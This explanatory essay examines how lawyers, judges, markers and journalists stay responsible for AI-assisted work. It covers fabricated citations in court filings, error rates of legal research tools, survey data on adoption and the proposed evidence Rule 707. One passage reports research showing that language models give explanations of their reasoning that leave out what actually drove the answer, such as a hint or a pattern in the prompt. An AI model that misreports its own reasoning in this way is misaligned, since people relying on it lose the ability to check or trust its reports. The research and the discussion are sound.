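# Professional duties when using AI in courts, academic grading and journalism

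## The duties of lawyers, judges, markers and journalists, and the tools they now use

Lawyers, judges, examiners and journalists put their names to documents that affect other people's cases, qualifications and reputations. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many of them have used generative AI (software that produces text by predicting likely continuations of its input) to help write those documents or find material for them. The professional rules they work under mostly predate the software and make the person who signs the finished work responsible for it. The practical difficulty is deciding what that person must do when part of the work came from a program whose workings nobody in the office can explain.

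Errors in such work affect particular people. In October 2026 a federal judge in Brooklyn found that the lawyer defending an online content creator against a defamation claim had cited a case that an AI tool made up, and warned that the lawyer had put his client's interests at risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026). In July 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew a ruling that had allowed a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix to continue, after the company's lawyers found that the ruling included quotations that do not appear in the cases it cited. In Massachusetts that summer, AI scoring software gave the wrong mark to hundreds of essays in the state's school tests. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* recommended novels for summer reading that do not exist and attributed them to living authors such as Isabel Allende.

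### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is the main rule governing what lawyers file in US federal courts. A lawyer who files a brief certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. Each state's professional conduct rules also cover competence and candour towards the court. New York's candour rule forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement of law, so a lawyer who never read a cited case might argue that they did not know the statement was false. Rule 11 leaves much less room for that defence. In the Brooklyn ruling that Greenberg Traurig summarise, Judge Margo Brodie held that Rule 11 obliges lawyers to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities"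 they rely on.

A judge vouches that the decision is the judge's own and that the published reasons are the actual reasons for it. Accurate citations matter too, but a ruling would still be defective if someone other than the judge had decided the case. The losing side reads the reasons to work out whether to appeal, and an appeal court reviews them on the assumption that they explain the result. Codes of judicial conduct contain this duty. The Code of Conduct for United States Judges requires judges to hear and decide the matters that come to them. The Bangalore Principles of 2002, an international model for many countries' codes, list independence, competence and diligence among a judge's obligations.

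A marker who awards a mark is claiming that it reflects the student's work measured against the criteria. The rules are usually the university's own assessment regulations or, for school examinations in England, the conditions that the regulator Ofqual sets for exam boards. English law gives the marker's opinion unusual protection. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which hears students' complaints in England and Wales, cannot consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. The adjudicator defines this as judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, so a decision does not qualify merely because an academic made it. In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson infers that a student cannot dispute the expert's view but can dispute whether an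 expert ever formed one. His inference is not a ruling, but it seems right, because who or what decided the mark is a question of fact.

Journalists vouch that the people they quote said those words and that the facts they report are true. The Editors' Code of Practice, which binds most British newspapers through the press regulator IPSO, begins by requiring the press to take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information. The Society of Professional Journalists in the United States has a similar code but no means of enforcing it. Neither country requires journalists to hold a licence, so a careless reporter cannot be struck off. Instead, employers, regulators where they exist, and courts applying libel law enforce the duty.

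All of these are non-delegable duties, in the sense that the duty stays with the person who signs, whoever or whatever did the work. The signer can hand over the work but cannot hand over the answer for it. The idea is much older than AI. In 1989, in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, the US Supreme Court held that the penalty for a baseless filing fell on the lawyer who had signed it and not on his firm, because Rule 11 existed to bring home to the signer a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". (An amendment in 1993 made firms answerable too, alongside the signer.)

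Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a partner must make reasonable efforts to see that junior lawyers and other helpers behave properly. The partner is responsible for a junior's misconduct if they ordered it, approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A partner who supervised sensibly may therefore not be responsible if they signed nothing, but is in a worse position if they signed the work. Newsrooms have no such rulebook, but they also expect editors to take responsibility for their reporters' work. The two most senior editors of the *New York Times* resigned in 2003 after one of their reporters, Jayson Blair, turned out to have invented and copied material. American judges have long let law clerks, often recent graduates, write first drafts of opinions that go out under the judge's name alone.

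This older law of delegation matters for AI because people often sign work that somebody else used AI to prepare. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) asked US federal judges about AI in their chambers, and some said they did not know whether their staff used it. One judge used no AI tools but received research findings from a spouse who did. Signers who avoid AI themselves may therefore still sign work that relies on it.

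### How generative AI produces text

The programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Written out, the probability of a passage made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

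which is just the probability of each token given everything before it, multiplied together. Developers get useful probabilities by training the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. They then train it further, on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing it.

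The formula has no term for truth. Models still produce true statements most of the time, because the training text repeats well-known facts so often that the likely continuation is also the correct one, and later training helps. Errors arise where a model has learned the form of an answer without its content, and legal citations are a very good example. The citation in the Brooklyn case, "A.M. v. City of New York, 2022 WL 17543173", has a party known by initials, a city that people often sue, a year, and a number in the format used by the legal database Westlaw. Every part is plausible, but the case does not exist. Content that an AI system invents and presents as real is usually called a hallucination, though "fabrication" is a plainer word.

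One of the judges who replied to Jaitley and colleagues said that a law clerk had written a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for one on the same question. The AI memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used, so the ratio can't be generalized to other AI tools. But the example illustrates that polish is a poor guide to a memo's contents, because AI tools write by predicting text, which works well for grammar and legal idiom.

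Many tools now search before they write. The software turns the question into a query, retrieves passages from a database or the web, and adds them to the text that the model continues, usually with links to the documents. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It makes invented cases much rarer, because the model can copy a citation from a retrieved document instead of composing one. The model still generates its account of what the case decided by prediction, though, and that account can be wrong even when the case is real. A false account of a real source is a misstatement. Jaitley and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare legal research products with general chatbots. They write that access to case databases lets the legal products reduce the risk of fake cases, but that errors such as a wrong summary of a holding are harder to eliminate. Looking up a case's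 name will catch a fabrication, but someone has to read the case to catch a misstatement.

### Drafting, finding and judging

What the signer needs to check depends on whether the tool was used for drafting, finding or judging. In drafting, the professional has already decided the content and the software puts it into prose. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey of judges, sometimes decides a case first and then has AI draft the ruling, in areas of law he knows well. In finding, the software searches for sources or extracts information from documents, such as a precedent, a date in a medical record or a quotation from a transcript. In judging, the software proposes the outcome, such as who should win, what mark an essay deserves or which witness to believe.

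Professionals can reliably correct errors in what an AI tool finds by opening the source and comparing, though this is tedious. Someone who knows what a draft should say can see its errors if they read it properly. A proposed mark or verdict has no original document to compare against, so the only real check is for professionals to reach their own view of the work, which takes up much of the time the tool saved.

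The boundary between these tasks and judging is not always clear. Leaving a witness out of a summary of evidence involves a judgement about which testimony matters, and a fluent draft can supply a reason that the judge never had. In the survey of judges, the figure for decision-making depends heavily on what is counted. Of the 110 judges who answered the question about uses, 33 did legal research with AI, 17 reviewed documents with it, and only two drafted documents for filing in a case, such as orders and opinions. Two reported using it to make decisions and five to inform them. Yet Jaitley and colleagues put "decision making" at 10.9%, because they included the preparation of questions for a hearing.

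Marking combines drafting and judging more awkwardly than the work of the other professions does. *Staff perceptions of AI 2025* (2025), from Jisc, the UK body that provides digital services to universities and colleges, describes staff who use AI to mark answers that are simply right or wrong, draft feedback and check work against the grading criteria, with some trying it on whole assignments. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found that assessing students made up 7% of educators' use of it, against 57% for developing courses, as Campus Technology's *Top 3 Faculty Uses of Gen AI* (2025) reports. Educators who graded with Claude often had it do significant parts of the grading, Anthropic's Drew Bent says in a report from Connecticut Public (2025), though it is unclear whether any of those assessments fed into real grades. In a companion survey, which was very small, 22 faculty members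 rated grading as the task the chatbot did least effectively.

### How many use them

The most careful recent figures are for judges. In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues contacted a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in the courts they studied. Of the 112 who replied, just over 60% said they had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Because the response rate was 22%, judges with strong feelings for or against AI may be over-represented, and only six appeal judges answered. Some judges also gave inconsistent answers, which makes the self-reports less reliable. When asked about tools by name, 38.4% said they never used any of them, but when later asked what they used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of the judges who chose that answer had just reported using at least one of the named tools, three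 of them weekly.

Trade surveys suggest that the lawyers who file in front of these judges use AI considerably more than the judges do. In Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), the figure in the title comes from a survey of more than 700 lawyers. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law-firm attorneys reported using AI at least once a week, and the share using it three or more times a week had risen from 27% to 47% in a year. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports that the software company 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025. According to the ABA Journal, nearly 70% of them used general-purpose AI tools for work and 42% used tools built for law. Among judges, however, more had used Westlaw's AI research tools (38.4%) than ChatGPT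 (28.6%). The lawyers' preference for general-purpose tools is riskier for citations, at least when a chatbot answers without searching.

University figures for AI use are high, but most cover teaching in general. The Digital Education Council, an international higher-education body, collected more than 45,000 responses from students and staff in 35 countries and found that 77% of faculty used AI to help them teach, according to The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI* (2026). The share was 78% in Europe and 54% in the United States and Canada, according to the University of Kansas' *Worldwide, faculty express optimism about AI; in the U.S., not so much*. In North America, the share of faculty who expect to use AI in future teaching fell from 76% in 2025 to 67% in 2026 (Digital Education Council, 2026).

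None of that shows how many people mark with AI. A University of British Columbia (UBC) survey comes closer, although its relevant figure is for drafting feedback rather than choosing marks. UBC reports that 41% of the 489 faculty who responded had not used generative AI for teaching. Of the 288 who had, 18% used it to write or draft feedback to students. That is about one in nine of all respondents, far below the headline adoption rates.

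The one good sample of journalists' AI use is getting old. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* draws on a broadly representative sample of 1,004 UK journalists surveyed between August and November 2024, 56% of whom used AI professionally at least once a week. Neil Thurman, who worked on the report, explains in it that earlier large surveys had mostly reached early adopters or had mixed current use with plans. The newer figures come from companies that sell services to the public relations trade. Cision surveyed nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets and found that about a fifth use no AI, down from a third a year earlier, according to Abramo (2026), in *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches*. Media Minute's *Tool Of The Trade* (2026) reports that 82% of journalists in Muck Rack's survey use at least one AI tool. The two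 figures agree closely, which is somewhat reassuring because neither comes from the kind of representative sample Thurman wanted. Like judges, journalists in the UK survey used AI most often to find things, with initial newsgathering ahead of processing information and of writing or rewriting copy, according to the summary by Thäsler-Kordonouri et al.

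## When it is reasonable to rely on a tool one cannot explain

For almost everyone in those surveys, a language model is an opaque tool, meaning one whose user cannot say how it reached a given output. Opacity alone is not a reason to stop using it. Prosecutors rely on breath-test machines, judges on medical experts and lecturers on spreadsheets, and few of them could explain any of these in detail. That reliance was sometimes unacceptable, and it matters why it was acceptable in the other cases.

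In *State v. Chun* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Jersey allowed prosecutors to use results from a breath-testing device, the Alcotest 7110, after defence experts had examined its source code and found faults. The court held that the device was reliable enough, provided that the state corrected a programming error and handed over calibration records. British courts trusted Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, much more readily. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the people who ran post office branches had no access to the records that might have provided it. Courts across the UK convicted more than 900 of them, many over shortfalls that existed only in Horizon's accounts.

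There are three reasonable grounds for relying on an opaque tool. Users can check each output against a source, know the tool's measured error rate on similar work, or inspect the reasoning that led to the output, either themselves or through someone competent. Which of these is available depends at least as much on the task as on the tool.

### Why trust in experts does not transfer easily

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that educated people know much of what they know because someone else has the evidence. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, reporting an experiment that none of them could have carried out alone. If knowing something required holding all the evidence for it, nobody, including the authors, would know the result. Hardwig concluded that a layperson has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think that an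 expert has good reason to believe it. He added that insisting on thinking for oneself outside one's own field is often irrational.

On this view, a lawyer may rely on a tool without understanding it, but needs some reason to think it reliable. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists the evidence a layperson can use to judge an expert: the expert's arguments, whether other experts agree, credentials, signs of bias, and track record. Hardwig stressed in a later paper that relying on experts also means relying on their honesty, their care and their awareness of the limits of their knowledge.

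Much of the evidence on Goldman's list is missing with a chatbot. It has no licence to lose, and it presents invented citations in the same confident tone as real ones. Agreement between two chatbots is weak evidence, because their developers trained them on much of the same text. A lawyer could trust the company that sells the tool, which does employ experts, but the company has an obvious interest in selling it. That leaves track record as the most useful item on the list, though someone has to record how the tool performs.

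### Checking the output

If the user can check the output, the tool's reliability matters much less. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that $2^{67}-1$ is not a prime number by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. His audience did not need to know how he had found the two numbers, because anyone could do the multiplication. A lawyer who reads a case that an AI tool suggested is in the same position, because their belief about what the case decided now rests on the case itself. Comparing a statement with its original source in this way verifies it, but asking a second AI system whether the first was right does not, because both can make the same mistake.

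Verification takes time and covers only what the tool returned. A lawyer can read all six cases the tool lists and never learn of a seventh that goes against the client. This matters because the American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to tell the court about binding decisions that directly oppose their client's position and that the other side has missed.

### Measuring how often the tool is wrong

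In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know everything about it that bears on whether its results deserve belief. He called it essentially opaque if human limits prevent them from ever knowing all of this. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to follow, but language models also fit the definition. Even if a developer printed out every number inside a model, a reader would not know which ones mattered to a given answer.

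The philosophers Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people can gain knowledge from a simulation even if it remains partly opaque. They describe opacity as difficulty in accessing the steps that would justify a result and in surveying those steps as a whole. Their solution, computational reliabilism, adapts an older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people who know no optics trust their eyesight because it is usually right.

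Durán and Formanek give four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is engineers' tests of whether the software computes what it should and whether its results match the world. The second is whether the results hold up when the assumptions change. The third is the record of past successes and failures, and the fourth is the knowledge of the experts who build and use the simulation. Durán and Formanek think that much of the argument extends to other uses of computers, but only where the right methods for establishing reliability are in place. Durán has since applied computational reliabilism to algorithms more broadly in *Beyond transparency* (2025).

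In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London argues that doctors should prefer an accurate system that nobody can explain to a less accurate, explainable one, provided that someone has demonstrated its accuracy for the particular use. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that researchers still do not fully understand how lithium steadies mood. Medicine also has a long history of treatments that had persuasive explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful.

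It's unclear how far this applies to courts and universities. A drug trial can count how many patients recover. Nobody can find out later whether an essay deserved 64, so a study of marking accuracy has to compare the tool with human markers, who disagree among themselves. London is also concerned with what serves patients best overall, whereas a losing litigant has a claim to reasons in their own case.

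Validating a tool means measuring how often it is right on work similar to the work it will be used for, and the hard part is deciding what counts as similar. Philosophers call a version of this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that the solutions proposed up to then had failed. Suppose ChatGPT answers a question about New Jersey insurance law. That answer can be grouped with a chatbot's answers to legal questions, with its answers about insurance, or with the answers from whichever version of the model OpenAI was running that week. Each group may have a different error rate, so a rate measured on last year's model, or on essays from a different course, may be of little use in judging the work at hand.

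Small tests also prove less than they seem to. Suppose someone tries a tool on $n$ items and finds no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, and errors occurred independently, the chance of such a clean run would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that the test leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A tool that has summarized 60 contracts without a mistake could still have an error rate of nearly 5%, and it takes about 300 flawless summaries to bring that figure down to 1%. Even 1% may be too high for some work. If each of the 30 citations in a brief has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1-0.99^{30}$, or about 26%. A lawyer can use error rates to choose a research tool, but still has to read the cases.

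### Inspecting the reasoning

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case where measured accuracy would have misled a hospital. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, made of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in danger. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others that they could not see.

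London could fairly reply that a trial of the model in use, rather than a test on old records, would have exposed the problem. But such trials are rare outside medicine, and people suffer while researchers gather the evidence.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for using models that people can inspect. She thinks such models are often as accurate as opaque ones, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and criminal record. Some US courts predict reoffending with COMPAS, a commercial tool that can draw on more than a hundred items of information. Rudin points to a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as well. She also objects to using separate software to explain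 an opaque model's results afterwards. If the explanations match the model in 90% of cases, they are wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

Her argument is strongest where the output is a score or a prediction, including marks and accusations of cheating. It is much weaker where the output is prose, because nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that can draft a legal memo. Readable rules can also reward the wrong things. In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and a group of students built a program that generated meaningless essays, and commercial marking software gave the essays high scores.

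When a user asks a chatbot for its reasons, the reply is more generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and produced plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint placed in the question, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

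Another Anthropic team traced how a smaller Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. All these models are old now and the rates may differ in newer ones, but users still have no way to tell whether an explanation is accurate.

People also misreport their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who strongly preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings. When asked why, none mentioned its position. On this view, it is unfair to demand better explanations from software than from a human marker or judge.

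That reply is partly right. A stated reason can be useful even if it did not cause the answer, because a reader can test it. An argument that a claim is out of time is good or bad regardless of where it came from. But testing the argument only checks the output and doesn't show what else influenced the answer. A student who asks why their essay got 58 wants to know what the mark depended on, and a plausible paragraph about weak structure doesn't tell them that if the software based the mark on length.

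### Finding, quoting, marking and detecting

Of the four tasks, finding cases is the one where relying on an unexplained tool is easiest to justify, because the lawyer can read whatever the tool suggests. Reading those cases won't show what the tool missed, so a lawyer who needs a complete search must also search by other means or estimate how much the tool misses. Lawyers already have experience with such estimates. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal magistrate judge in New York approved using software to find the relevant documents among about three million emails. The plan included sampling the documents the software had rejected to estimate how many relevant ones it had missed. Neither side needed to know how the software ranked any particular email.

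A quotation is even easier to check in one respect, because a text search will show whether the words appear in the transcript. The journalist still has to read the surrounding passage, since an exact quotation can mislead if the speaker was describing a view in order to reject it. If software also produced the transcript, the journalist should check the quotation against the recording.

A mark can't be checked against anything like the recording. The university can validate the tool by having experienced markers mark a sample of essays from the same course without seeing the AI marks, then comparing the two sets (a later section covers how closely they tend to agree). Close agreement would justify some confidence in the marks as a group, but it would not show that any particular mark is right. Unusual essays most need a careful reader and are least like the sample, so the marker has to form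 their own view of them.

Flagging an essay as machine-written is the hardest use to justify. Plagiarism software shows the student's passage alongside the text it matches, so the accuser and the accused can both argue about the resemblance. An AI detector typically gives a percentage, with no original to compare against. Highlighted sentences don't help much, because they only show where the score was high. The student can offer drafts or explain the essay in person, but that is separate evidence about who wrote it and does not explain the score.

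Even a low measured error rate may not be enough to justify relying on a detector. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a reason for doubt in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Suppose that 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 paid. Any given spectator is then more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win a lawsuit against one of them on that basis, because none of the evidence concerns what that person did. A detection score is better evidence because it depends on the student's own text. But interpreting the score still depends on how the detector performed on other people's essays, and the student has no way to show that theirs is an exception.

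### The understanding that lawyers need

In July 2024, the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies Model Rule 1.1, on competence, to generative AI. Lawyers do not have to become experts in the technology, but they need a reasonable understanding of what the specific tool they use can and cannot do, according to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI, ABA Says Lawyers Must Have* (2024). They can acquire this understanding themselves or draw on the expertise of others, as Foley's *ABA Says Lawyers Must Understand AI* explains, and they have to keep it up to date as the technology changes. The association's opinions are advisory, though state bars and courts often follow them.

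In practice, a lawyer should know how a tool can fail. They should know whether it searches a case database or generates citations without one, and what happens to the client information they type in. They do not need to know what the numbers inside the model represent. Opinion 512 also covers client confidentiality, supervision of staff, candour to courts, and fees.

Under the opinion, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of long contracts does not necessarily have to read every contract in full if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of the contracts and found them accurate. Relying on a measured error rate in this way seems sensible for a first pass through a large collection, if the sample is big enough. But a lawyer cannot check only a sample of the citations in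 a brief, because Rule 11 still requires them to read the authorities they rely on.

### Proposed Rule 707

US courts have a stricter test for expert evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Lawyers associate the test with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, a method's known error rate. An expert who relies on an AI tool has to show that the tool is reliable too.

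But a party can try to introduce the tool's output without an expert. In its May report, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describes a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

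Proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence to the Rule 702 standard whenever the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. It would apply to evidence at trial, not to briefs. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025, with the Justice Department dissenting, to publish a first version, which was open for public comment until February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Association for Justice argued that the phrase "machine-generated evidence" was broad enough to cover routine material such as location data and surveillance footage. Other critics said that the cost of technical experts would favour the richer side.

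In a letter, the Justice Department forecast "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" and said existing rules were enough, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. But civil and criminal litigators warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

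The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules redrafted the rule in response. The new version applies to "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, although a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. In the accompanying note, the committee suggests that judges ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the opponent knows enough about how it works. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not proved it reliable. But the party can overcome that by having an expert show how developers trained the system and, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

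The draft starts from something like Rudin's suspicion of opaque systems, then allows London's answer to it. It places the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the evidence. That seems a fair way to divide the risk, since the party offering the output chose the tool and usually has better access to it.

The rule is not in force, and its prospects worsened over 2026. On 7 May the committee decided to consult technology experts before putting the new version out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the experts who met the committee in Boston on 15 October struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules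 project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

Bellin has proposed treating AI output as hearsay instead. Witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, with many exceptions, and he would apply the same rule to what an AI system "told" them. The committee thinks the existing hearsay rule probably does not apply, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin would therefore change the definition of hearsay. Courts would then not need a new reliability test, but they would still have to decide what counts as AI, the question on which the Boston panels got stuck.

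For now, when a witness can operate a system but not explain it, a federal judge can apply Federal Rule of Evidence 901, which lets a party authenticate the system's output with evidence that the system "produces an accurate result". This standard of proof is considerably lower than the standard for expert testimony.

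## How errors arise and why a careful reader misses them

Antonio Miller sued Colorado's tax department without a lawyer over its efforts to collect tax connected with his restaurant. A magistrate judge recommended dismissing his claims, and Miller filed objections. On 30 September 2026, in *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, Judge Nina Wang struck the objections that contained inaccurate citations, several of which appeared to be AI-generated. According to Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026), some citations had basic faults, such as naming the wrong court. Others identified a real case correctly but misdescribed it, including one that had come out the opposite way from what Miller claimed. Wang refused to let him file corrected objections and ordered him to explain what he had done to check the citations.

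Some of these faults take more work to catch than others. Looking up a misdescribed case confirms only that the case exists, which may make the reader more confident in the error.

### What it takes to catch each error

An invented source is the easiest error to catch, because a search for it finds nothing or something else. The Journal of Accountancy describes a Tax Court case in which a taxpayer's lawyer cited four decisions to argue that a notice of unpaid tax was invalid without a handwritten signature. The court thought a language model had probably invented three of them. One was "*Cacchillo*, 130 T.C. 132", but page 132 of that volume falls in the middle of a different case, about tax relief for innocent spouses.

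A search that finds nothing proves little if the database is incomplete. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI systems can spot false citations in US legal briefs. Their test material included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener, a large free database of court opinions, could not match to a case. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription could check most of these in minutes. People without a subscription may have to pay up to $100 per search.

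Checking that a source exists does not expose an invented quotation from it. In *Lipe v. Albuquerque Public Schools* (2025), the plaintiff replaced some faulty citations with real cases, but one of those cases did not contain the words quoted from it. Reading the quotation carefully would not have revealed this. Liu and colleagues made false quotations for their test by swapping a word or two for synonyms, changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions", for example. A judge could have written either phrase, and a reader can tell which is real only by searching the decision's text.

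To catch a misstatement, a reader has to understand the source as well as read it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that whether a decision supports a claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings, among other things. Even an accurately quoted statute may no longer apply. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research tool that reported a formula still in Michigan's code as the state's method for calculating unemployment benefit, although the formula covers only benefit years starting before October 2000. General-purpose models have similar trouble with changes in the law. In the tests on Indian law in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), models did well on settled contract principles, but their rate of confident errors peaked at 31.7% on recent changes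 such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because there is nothing on the page to check. The reader has to know the field well enough to notice what is missing, and experts miss things too. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend six months on each annual comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. Afane and colleagues used that comparison as an answer key for testing AI tools and found that the lawyers had left out 135 provisions.

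Journalists face the same range of errors. A search of any large bookshop's website would have exposed the invented novels in the *Chicago Sun-Times*. Missing context is harder to spot. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get their facts right and still fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. A fact-checker who checked such an answer sentence by sentence would find nothing to correct.

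### Error rates in legal tools

The best-known figures are out of date. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) was the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools, meaning the researchers committed to a method before collecting results. The tools retrieved legal documents before answering, yet they hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its cited source did not support it, so these percentages are not rates of invented cases. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%, according to LawNext (2024).

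Both companies have replaced or extended those products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study did not cover Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. The newer products still produce errors that reach courts. In April 2026 a court found mistakes in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*. In October another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, as *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports. These two cases don't show how often the tools make errors.

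One newer test is encouraging. For *VLAIR* (2025), the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and compared their answers with those of lawyers doing traditional research. All four scored above the lawyers and within four points of one another, according to LawNext (2025). Alexi reported that its product was accurate on 80% of questions, against 71% for the lawyers. But the market leaders did not take part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the results don't cover the tools most law firms buy.

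Afane and colleagues tested the market leaders on a harder task. They put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance to the tools that Westlaw and Lexis sell for comparing the law of all fifty states. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%, while answering yes to everything would have scored 50%. Lexis's tool found only 29% of the provisions it should have found, whereas Westlaw's reported hundreds that were not in the answer key, often because it had found a real statute on a related subject. When asked which states may deduct overpaid food assistance from unemployment benefit, Westlaw's tool wrongly named 20, partly because it misread statutes on child support.

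There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. They cover one area of law, and Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background given with each question. The answer key was also incomplete. Afane and colleagues corrected it in full only for STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, and STARA's score rose from 83% to 92%. But the gaps in the key explain little of Westlaw's result, because when the researchers examined 47 of its apparent false claims, only five turned out to be right.

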